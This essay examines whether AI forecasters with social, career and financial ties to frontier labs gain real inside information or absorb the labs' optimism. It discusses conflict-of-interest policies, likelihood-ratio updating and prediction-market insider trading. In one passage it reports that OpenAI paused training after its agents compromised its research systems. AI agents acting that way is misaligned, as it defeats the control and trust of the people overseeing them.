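# Do Forecasters Close to AI Labs Get Inside Information or Absorb the Labs' Optimism?

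## The forecasters and their ties to the labs

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters usually give it as a probability distribution, with, say, a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Some timelines are for AI that can replace a company's programmers, and others are for AI that beats human experts at nearly everything. Still others are for "transformative AI", a loose term for systems that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Officials, charities and people choosing a career plan around these dates.

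Much of the evidence for AI forecasts is held by a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lab staff work with new models before the public does, but they also have financial and other reasons to expect great things of them. Independent forecasters, the people or groups who publish AI forecasts but don't work for a frontier lab, should provide a second opinion. But many of the best-known ones live near the labs in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they share friends, offices, former employers and donors with the people whose progress they are trying to predict.

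A few organisations do most of this work. The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a month-by-month story of the arrival of superhuman AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. It measures more than it forecasts, but other people's forecasts rely heavily on its measurements. Epoch AI collects data on computing power, benchmarks and spending. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted, and its researchers publish timelines on the side. AI Impacts is known for surveying large numbers of AI researchers about their timelines. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded several of these groups and a large share of AI safety research. For years it also employed its own forecasters,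 including Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 estimated a timeline from the computing power of the human brain.

### Information or influence

Closeness to the labs could make a forecast more accurate. An outsider with a friend at OpenAI may learn an unreleased model's test scores, that a large training run failed, or how much of the company's code its AI now writes. These facts are inside information, known within the lab but not public. If the inside-information hypothesis is right, such facts explain why forecasters near the labs expect what they do, and everyone else should give those forecasters extra weight.

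The rival hypothesis is that social influence shapes the forecasts: the forecasters adopt a view or a mood because people around them hold it, without getting new evidence. Someone whose housemates and old colleagues all expect superhuman AI within three years will find that date normal and 2045 eccentric. A forecast formed this way repeats the labs' opinion, so anyone who treats it as a separate opinion is counting the labs twice.

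A forecaster can get inside information and absorb a lab's optimism from the same conversation. Suppose a lab researcher watches an unreleased model finish a hard piece of research, shortens her own timeline by two years, and tells a forecaster over dinner that things are moving very fast. The forecaster then shortens their timeline too. Part of that change rests on what the model did, which her remark conveys only vaguely, and part may rest on how shaken she looked. Confidentiality makes the two harder to separate, because she can express alarm without being free to disclose the test result behind it.

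The organisations around the labs behave as if inside information were real. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists mistakes its staff could easily make, including forecasting on public prediction markets about topics on which they may have inside knowledge. Another is confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, which helps others work out what it does have. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames (the published example is "playful-panda") even when both people in the conversation know which model they mean. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* groups prediction-market bets with shares and forbids staff to trade on material nonpublic information. So nonpublic facts reach people outside the labs often enough for two employers to write rules about them. If people follow these rules, those facts won't appear openly in anyone's forecast.

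A tie between a forecaster and a lab can convey inside information, optimism or both. Documents can often show that the tie exists, but much less often what it has conveyed.

### Households and families

The best-documented family tie, and one of the oldest, appears on the page where Open Philanthropy published its case for a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, in March 2017. Open Philanthropy disclosed there that Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, was engaged to Daniela Amodei, the sister of OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal.

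Both Amodeis then became vice-presidents at OpenAI and later left to help found Anthropic, where Dario is now chief executive and Daniela president. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, disclosed in his writing that she held equity in both companies. She had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. When a reader asked how he would handle the conflict, Karnofsky replied that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning it and might still decide that it prevented him from working on AI safety standards at all. He now works at Anthropic, as Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which concludes that METR is not. In *About Us*, the AI Futures Project thanks Karnofsky, among others, for reviewing drafts of *AI 2027*.

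This disclosure is very strong evidence of a tie because it came from the people concerned. It shows that the head of a major funder of AI safety work shared a home with two OpenAI researchers while his organisation was deciding whether to fund their employer. It doesn't show what they told him about the pace of research, or whether any of it shaped his expectations about AI.

Nothing comparable exists for most other households. Claims about who has lived with whom circulate online, but usually without documents to support them, so they are weak evidence. Gyges quotes a METR report acknowledging that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". This is stronger evidence, because an organisation that promotes itself as impartial gains nothing by exaggerating such ties. However, the quoted sentence does not specify how many people have these ties or how strong they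 are.

### Offices

Keycard records make shared workplaces easier to document than friendships. In August 2021 Lightcone, the Berkeley group that runs the discussion site LessWrong, opened the Lightcone Offices for people working on existential risk and for members of the overlapping effective altruist and rationalist communities. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, while rationalists try to reason better and took an early interest in the dangers of AI. Habryka and Pace (2023), in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, published a graph of unique keycard visitors for each week of 2022 and estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices in total, including guests and partygoers. Rent was $70,000 a month, and food and drink cost about $35,000 a month. Three organisations had their main office there, including AI Impacts.

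Lightcone closed the offices in March 2023. Ben Pace's reasons were partly practical: the team had two sites to look after, an office is hard to experiment with, and the members invested less in one another than he had hoped. A few months earlier, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading donor to effective altruism, had collapsed in fraud. The collapse strengthened Oliver Habryka's existing doubts about whether the whole network of people and projects was doing good, and he no longer wanted to spend money and effort on making it grow. He wrote that one of the main effects of talking about AI risk had been to get people excited about building AI. He also worried that Lightcone and Constellation, another shared workspace in Berkeley, had together worsened an inner circle that people feared being excluded from.

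Habryka said many people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, had told him that they found it hard to think clearly in the Berkeley milieu and thought better after leaving. He added that he did not really know whether the evidence supported this. Another user of the offices, replying to the announcement, estimated that talking to so many researchers there had more than tripled the speed at which they learned the field. Both accounts are self-reports, and they could both be accurate, since people can pick up opinions as easily as facts in a building full of informed people.

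The Lightcone figures show that forecasters and safety researchers worked side by side, but not whether lab staff were among them, because the visitor counts are not broken down by employer. The evidence is stronger for Constellation. METR has stated that it works out of Constellation and that the centre hosts some AI lab staff. Lauren Mangla, managing director of the AI Futures Project, previously worked at Constellation, where she made decisions on membership and events.

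Lightcone kept bringing people together. It had once planned to move the offices to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, which it turned into Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and workshops. Its staff also built the website for *AI 2027*. The evidence about who meets whom at Lighthaven, and what they tell each other, is mostly attendees' stories.

### Careers in both directions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, worked at OpenAI as a governance researcher on scenario planning until 2024, and when he left he called for the top AI companies to be more transparent. *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed its scenario, along with trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback. Few independent forecasters have so openly claimed a lab background as evidence. But Kokotajlo had been out of the company for about a year when the scenario appeared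 in April 2025, long enough in this field that his inside knowledge could have become outdated. He already expected fast progress when he published his first detailed AI scenario in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI.

The project's contact with lab staff went beyond one man's memory. The project has run more than 30 rounds of a tabletop exercise, a four-hour game in which players act out the months after a company builds a superhuman programmer. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hundreds of people read drafts of *AI 2027*. Those who agreed to be thanked by name include Cotra, Karnofsky, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, but also Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about the current approach to AI. The list extends beyond a circle of friends, though many of the people on it know each other well.

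Others have moved from the independent groups to the labs. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written its report on how much computing power it would take to match the brain, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving for Anthropic to work on the character and guiding principles of its model, Claude. In discussions of the move, readers asked why someone responsible for judging whether Claude was fit for release would accept shares that might lose their value if he decided it wasn't.

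METR's staff come from inside and outside the labs. Beth Barnes, its founder, did alignment research at OpenAI until 2022, and Tom Cunningham came from OpenAI more recently. Cotra came from Open Philanthropy, and METR's staff list also includes Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts readers long associated with Redwood Research. People who make such moves stay in contact with the labs as part of the job. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says she often talks to researchers at AI companies about how they learn from one another's published reports. She also argues for bringing in scientists from outside the companies, because they come from "a different milieu" and stand to gain much less than company employees do if AI development speeds up.

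These moves are public record, so careers are the easiest tie to verify, but it is also easy to read too much into them. A person who already expects powerful AI soon has an obvious reason to join a lab or a group that watches the labs, so an outlook shared by employer and recruit may predate the job. Former colleagues also disagree. The post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, which also appeared on Redwood Research's blog, disputes an apparent claim by Anthropic that a new model had quadrupled its employees' productivity. Redwood is about as close to Anthropic socially as an outside group can be, yet the post argues for a lower figure.

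### Money

Some forecasters are connected to lab equity through their families or donors. Family ties, such as Karnofsky's, are the most direct. Among the donors, Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He invested personally rather than through Open Philanthropy, so some people think it a stretch to call the investment a conflict of interest for the grantmaker's staff. Jaan Tallinn, who led that round, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is one of the AI Futures Project's two main sources of money. The other is "a major individual donor" whom the project does not name, so outsiders cannot check whether that person owns lab shares.

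METR takes no payment from AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, though the labs do give it large amounts of free model use. Gyges objects that model use is what the labs sell, and that an organisation accepting millions of dollars' worth of it is hardly independent. The same essay also traces money from Coefficient Giving to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and from that programme to METR in a $10 million grant. The grants are well established, but Gyges only suspects that everyone understood from the start where the money would end up, and concedes that this cannot be proved.

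Donations from lab employees are the tie that has changed most. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a fundraising appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, provided that the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's total funding. She listed this among the conflicting incentives that METR was not immune from. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. Such a rule has mattered more since November 2026, when Anthropic went public and its employees' shares gained a market price. Employees who had been wealthy on paper could now make very large gifts, and safety nonprofits are a natural place for some of them to give. A group that accepts the money will depend on people whose wealth is tied to one lab's valuation, while a group that declines has to raise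 funds elsewhere and still compete for researchers with lab pay, which Barnes had already described as skyrocketing.

It is less clear which way this money would push a forecast. Short timelines suit a company raising capital, since they imply that its product will soon be worth an enormous amount, and critics of *AI 2027* have complained that its shakiest assumptions are also the ones OpenAI's investors would most like to believe. But short timelines are also the main argument for regulating the labs or slowing them down, which would cost shareholders money. A forecaster with a stake in a lab might therefore lean towards early dates and mild consequences. The AI Futures Project does publish early dates, but it also predicts catastrophe, which a financial stake would not easily explain.

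### Contracted access

A lab may also give outsiders access by agreement. The case that a tie carries information is strongest here, because the access is meant to provide it. An early METR statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, described the group's tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and stressed that there were no formal arrangements or access commitments. In February and March 2026, METR ran a larger pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, and published the results as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). By October, METR's researchers could use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani,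 2026) reported that one of the resulting studies drew on about 11 weeks of company data as well as staff interviews.

Contracted access leaves a written record, unlike dinner conversation. The evaluator can state what it saw, for how long and under what restrictions, and readers can discount its conclusions accordingly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives these details, and the restrictions were considerable.

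Access also makes its recipients dependent on the lab, which can withdraw it. Gyges emphasizes this, arguing that METR's researchers are clever people who know Anthropic can end their access. The worry is reasonable, but so far it rests on an argument from incentives. Nobody has produced a case in which METR softened a finding to keep its access.

The agreement itself can be secret. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, with money from OpenAI, which also received most of the problems. Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing OpenAI's role until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced its new model's record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch later apologised for not being more open with them.

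### What the groups disclose

The organisations close to the labs have written conflict-of-interest rules that differ a good deal. The table compares those of METR, Coefficient Giving and Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo set out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

| Group | Money and the labs | Personal ties | What outsiders learn |
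|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No payment from AI companies; free model use; no donations from frontier-lab employees | A general commitment to reduce conflicts where possible | Any conflict that remains, in the assessment it affects |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that never depend on the result; no other grants or investments from companies it tests | Anyone with a financial interest in a company sits out its evaluation; no published rule on friends or partners | The rules |
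| Coefficient Giving | Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list | Staff who investigate grants list relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors at least once a year; the legal team may require them to step aside | The rules; the lists stay internal |

METR and Apollo both worry about keeping evaluators honest, but they disagree about whether evaluators should take the labs' money. METR thinks they should refuse it. Apollo thinks they should charge a fair price, as evaluators in older industries do, and accept nothing beyond the fee. Neither policy addresses friendships between evaluators and lab staff, which are the ties that matter most if moods spread through social contact.

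Coefficient Giving's rules cover friendship in more detail than the others' do, but the public sees none of the resulting disclosures. Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy published relationship disclosures in its grant write-ups, which is how the public learned about the household behind the OpenAI grant. It then stopped doing so by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, leaving a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that mattered to the case for a grant. If the OpenAI grant had come a year later, the public might never have learned about the household. Open Philanthropy explained that some disclosures had intruded on the privacy of staff and grantees without good reason. The change has some merit, because people probably list their close friends more fully for a company lawyer than for the internet, and the lawyer can act on the list. But outsiders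 can no longer judge for themselves how much a given tie should count.

The written policy has changed less since then. In an earlier summary, Open Philanthropy asked grant investigators for the same list of relationships and cited a staff member married to an executive at a grantee as an example of a lasting conflict. The current version drops that example and adds a passage discouraging staff from sitting on nonprofit boards, particularly those of grantees. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board would be hard to reconcile with that passage.

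Bak-Coleman (2026), an outside critic, examines a 19-page standard that METR applies to its own reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing groups. Its checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation works for the company or a direct competitor at the time, but not past or future employment. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Two of Bak-Coleman's examples come from METR. Cunningham worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and his recent employment there does not appear in that report's checklist. One of the people who assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist correctly recorded that no evaluator was employed there. METR disclosed the talks in the same report, although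 the checklist did not require it.

All these rules cover grants or evaluations of companies, not timelines. When a researcher at one of these groups publishes a date for superhuman AI on a personal blog, the published rules do not require anyone to disclose that a close friend at a lab read the draft, or that the date changed after a conversation with such a friend.

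## What lab staff know that outsiders do not

A lab employee can give a forecaster measurements, plans or judgements. Measurements are results the lab has recorded, such as an unreleased model's test scores or the speed of the lab's own research. Plans include when the lab intends to release a model and how much computing power it intends to buy. Judgements are the employee's own sense of how fast AI is advancing. A claim that superhuman AI is two years away is a judgement, even if the employee making it has seen many measurements.

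### Measurements, plans and judgement

Test scores usually stay private for only a few months, because anyone can test a model once the lab releases it. According to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4. During that time, its staff could learn roughly what the public would soon find out. This knowledge is excellent for predicting the next release but much less useful for predicting 2035, when the model will be many generations out of date.

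Some measurements stay private for years, including pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share this kind of data. In November 2026, OpenAI published its loss trend going back to GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's. Researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so an employee who knew the figures had a real advantage in predicting the next model or two. A trend over several years may also help a little with longer-range forecasts. But loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A past trend also doesn't show whether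 labs will have the money, chips and ideas needed to extend it.

Inside knowledge of a lab's plans goes out of date quickly. A secret release date is useful only until the release, and labs announce some of their goals anyway. In autumn 2025 OpenAI said it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its public target for a full automated AI researcher is March 2028. Knowing about orders for chips and data centres is useful for longer, because it takes a long time to turn them into trained models. Private knowledge of a very large order could reasonably shift a forecast for the next two or three years.

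Knowing only part of a lab's plan can also mislead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents compromised its research systems. In August OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure environments, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Extra work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, but an outsider who heard only about the drop would probably have concluded that OpenAI's research was slowing sharply.

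Of the three, lab staff share their judgement most freely, and only judgement directly concerns the next decade. But it may never be possible to check. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), published in August 2024, reports that Kokotajlo told Fortune after leaving OpenAI that he believed the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. "Fairly close" could mean two years or six, so it is hard to say even now how good a forecast it was.

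A judgement about the present is easier to check. The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told a reporter at a 2026 conference that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. In a later post, in September, OpenAI declared that it had met its goal of building a "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also disclosed in the post that over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Brown's remark gave outsiders early notice of what the company would soon announce, but not of how much help the agents still needed. Staff can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work.

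### How much a remark should move a forecast

The value of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To update a forecast, one converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress over the next few years will be fast. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The forecaster then visits friends at a lab and finds them very excited. Suppose lab staff would sound excited 95% of the time if progress were going to be fast, and 80% of the time if it were going to be slow. The likelihood ratio is then 95/80, or about 1.19. The new odds are about 0.51, so the visit should raise the forecast from 30% to about 34%.

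Suppose the forecaster instead sees a measurement that has a 60% chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds of fast progress rise to about 2.57 to 1, a probability of 72%.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 possible worlds are fast and 700 are slow. Staff are excited in 285 of the fast worlds and 560 of the slow ones, so someone who meets excited staff is still probably in a slow world. The measurement appears in 180 fast worlds and 70 slow ones, so seeing it means the world is probably fast.

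These numbers are invented, but the ratio for excitement is probably small, since the labs attract people who would be excited to work there at almost any rate of progress. A lack of excitement would be much more informative. On the same numbers, staff don't sound excited in 5% of fast worlds and 20% of slow ones, so a forecaster who found them unexcited should lower the probability of a fast world from 30% to about 10%.

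Confidentiality makes things worse, because a friend who has seen the measurement may be unable to mention it. Say she sounds impressed 90% of the time if she has seen it, and 50% if she hasn't, because she generally admires her employer's work. She will then sound impressed in 74% of fast worlds and 54% of slow ones.

| What the forecaster learns | Chance in a fast world | Chance in a slow world | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fast progress afterwards |
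|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff sound excited | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 34% |
| Staff do not sound excited | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% |
| The measurement itself | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |
| A friend who may have seen the measurement sounds impressed | 74% | 54% | 1.37 | 37% |

A fact that would justify a forecast of 72% justifies only 37% when the forecaster has to infer it from a friend's mood. A forecaster who trusts that mood as much as the number behind it will update far too much, even though the number is real.

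The ratio also depends on the question. A very high score from an unreleased model might be six times as likely if next year's models will be very strong as if they won't. But it might be only slightly more likely if AI will surpass the best human researchers by 2035 than if it won't, because next year's models are also very strong in many scenarios where that takes until 2050. The same inside information can therefore decide a forecast about the coming months while barely changing one about the coming decade.

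### What the labs now publish

In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about the prospect of AI that can do AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and the rest were in industry or at nonprofits. Seventeen of the 25 expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for their own use. But in the paper's breakdown of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, only half expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, while a fifth expected public release and the others thought it would depend on the company or the government.

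The most common reason for expecting labs to keep models secret, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. In ten interviews, people said that labs would rather use scarce computing power for research than for customers. One former lab researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. But in ten interviews, people argued that labs have to sell their best models to satisfy investors. In three, people doubted that labs could keep their lead private at all, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries.

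A year later, there was some evidence for both sides. In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from a model that outsiders could not use, which is roughly what the majority had predicted. But the labs had also begun to publish figures about their own research that an outsider in 2025 could have learned only from a friend who worked at one.

OpenAI's September post gave data up to mid-August. By then the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the research organisation as a whole ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents given tasks that would take a person two to four hours completed 46% of them without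 human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

The averages hide a lot of variation. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI had also changed the mix of tasks it gave agents, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement. They sampled ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra and credited them to humans, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

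Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provided similar figures in September. The Rundown AI reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the index. The 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so they don't show which lab has automated more.

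A well-connected forecaster's advantage has shrunk to weeks for the figures that labs choose to release. Someone who learned OpenAI's mid-August numbers on the day OpenAI compiled them would have been about three weeks ahead of everyone else. Three weeks still matters when things change this fast. By October the median researcher's daily AI use had reached $2,400, roughly four times the figure two months earlier if OpenAI counted it the same way both times. A former employee's memory of how the lab worked in the spring would have been badly out of date by autumn.

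But the labs decide what goes into these reports, and outsiders cannot tell from a published figure what the company left out. OpenAI says it will balance openness against protecting security and proprietary information. When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed in autumn 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some private measurements have become public, but probably not the ones forecasters would most like to see.

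### Lab researchers and university researchers

Field and colleagues also found that most researchers at frontier labs saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement. University researchers were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. We would expect this pattern if lab staff know important things that outsiders don't.

The reasons they gave fit the inside-information hypothesis less well. One former lab researcher put the difference down to first-hand experience, saying that people in the labs remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, and which objections from those years turned out to be false. That is a judgement, and much of the evidence behind it is public, since anyone could have used the models of 2021 and 2023. Two current lab researchers said they would watch the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, which METR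 publishes openly. One of them said that if the trend was right "you can put it on a calendar", and that reaching 40-hour tasks might take another five doublings. They may have known of better private evidence that they could not mention to an interviewer.

The four people who had left the labs held mixed views about the path ahead, although they too had once had access to private results. Four people can't settle much, and neither can the full sample, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get 25 participants and found ten of those 25 through professional contacts and recommendations. Still, if private facts alone had made lab researchers confident, one might expect them to stay confident after leaving.

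University opinion is also a biased baseline. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs ever better AI, risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. Some of the gap may therefore come from academics keeping their views to themselves.

### What staff may not pass on

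Because of their duty of secrecy, lab employees are much freer to share their opinions than measurements or plans. Forecasters who talk to them therefore miss much of the most useful evidence and hear the remarks that should barely change a forecast.

Until May 2024 OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise, except where the promise was mutual. In June a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking the leading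 labs to give up such agreements and to let employees raise concerns about risk. The signatories accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

The dispute was therefore more about criticism than about facts. Former employees became free to call OpenAI reckless, but they still couldn't publish its test scores. Before the change, outsiders were likely to hear less from unhappy former staff than from contented ones, which would have distorted their view of the company's safety more than of its speed. Kokotajlo also described a less formal constraint. He told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was appropriate. This is one critic's account; a spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was proud of its safety record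 and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

Outside evaluators work under restrictions too. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. Only the researchers directly involved in evaluating an unreleased model may know what it can do or which lab made it, and only they can see its output. Two METR employees may therefore have very different amounts of inside information. New staff practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

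METR's staff may comment on labs only on the basis of public information. They may say that METR found one lab's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no lab has a system close to being able to do a particular task, which is the kind of remark a forecaster would find most useful. Even an evaluator who follows this policy may be unable to keep private results from affecting their personal timeline, and readers of that timeline cannot tell how much those results shaped it.

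### Insiders on prediction markets

Prediction markets let people bet on whether something will happen, so trading there offers a rough test of whether private information is useful for forecasting. At least two cases are known at companies that run frontier labs. In one, OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 who, according to an internal message from its head of applications, Fidji Simo, had used confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* carried the story from WIRED. OpenAI has not disclosed the employee's name or trades, so what they bet on and whether they won are unknown.

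The sums are clearer in the other case. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with insider trading, alleging that he won more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to the Associated Press report *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The bets were on which people would top Google's list of trending searches for 2025, not on AI, and the engineer allegedly consulted the company's unpublished data. Prosecutors say he first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then placed new bets when the internal figures showed the singer D4vd ahead. Google said he had used a tool available to all its employees. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

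If the allegations are true, inside information can be extremely profitable on questions that a company's own records will settle within weeks. Polymarket has rewritten its rules to bar people from trading on questions where they may have confidential information. A lab employee betting on a model's release date would have the same kind of advantage as the Google engineer, because someone at the company has already written the date down. That advantage doesn't extend to predicting when AI will surpass the best human researchers, because no lab has a record of the answer.

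Trading records will also probably never show whether insiders have an advantage on such long-range questions. A bet on 2035 ties up money for years, so a lab employee who wanted to profit from a secret would nearly always choose a question that pays out sooner.

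## How optimism and urgency could spread without new evidence

Many lab staff, and many of the forecasters around them, expect AI to surpass the best human researchers soon. Public evidence may justify that expectation, but a group can also become more confident or more alarmed without learning anything new about AI. This can happen in several ways without anyone lying.

### Promises that raise money

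A lab has to pay for chips and researchers long before it knows what the resulting models will earn. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter especially when a technology still needs investment but nobody has shown what it is worth. This is one reason short timelines suit a lab that is raising capital.

*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos 2023), a thesis, draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in the UK, mostly about the years 2017 to 2019. Many said they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to win funding. They also worried that hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. So the incentive to exaggerate has limits, at least for researchers who think they will still be around when they are expected to deliver.

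Independent forecasters don't get the investors' money, so this incentive could only affect them indirectly. A lab's leaders might give investors an ambitious date. Employees hear it at work and come to believe it, partly because they own shares that will be worth more if it is right. They then mention it to friends as their own opinion. A forecaster who hears the date from someone sincere can't easily tell that it began as a pitch to investors. Each step is plausible, but nobody has traced a particular forecast through all of them.

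### Who joins and who stays

Selective hiring can make a belief the majority view at a lab without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 engineers expect transformative AI within ten years. If 10% of those 200 join a lab, but only 2% of the other 800 do, the lab will have 20 people who expect it within ten years and 16 who don't. That is 56% of the lab's staff, compared with 20% of the original group.

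Moving to Berkeley works the same way, because people who expect powerful AI soon have the most reason to pay Berkeley rents. The effect is stronger if people who start to doubt the early dates find other work and lose touch with the group. A forecaster who surveys their acquaintances will then find that most of them expect powerful AI soon, and may take this to be what the best-informed people think.

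The same selection would occur if the early dates were correct, so it isn't evidence against them. It only makes the number of people who believe them less informative. It also creates the conditions for social influence, because a newcomer without strong views joins a group that mostly agrees.

### Approval and the cost of dissent

Alarming forecasts attract more attention than dull ones. A few weeks after *AI 2027* came out, the team behind it reported that almost a million people had visited the website and that its members had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. A carefully argued report predicting nothing dramatic until the 2060s would probably have drawn less attention.

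A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that people hear a biased sample of forecasts, because a guess that AI will arrive shockingly soon is more likely to be repeated. As a corrective, the critic cited an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of AI that could do any task a human can. AI has advanced so quickly since then that the survey is a poor guide to when such AI will arrive, but it shows that expecting it within two or three years was unusual among AI researchers at the time.

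Dissent may also cost people funding. In a LessWrong discussion from early 2025, one critic of short timelines recalled bringing up human intelligence enhancement, a slow way of preparing for AI, with more than five people close to funders. All of them replied that it didn't matter because timelines were short. This is one person's memory of a few conversations, and funders who expect AI soon should turn down slow projects. But applicants will learn which opinion makes a grant easier to get.

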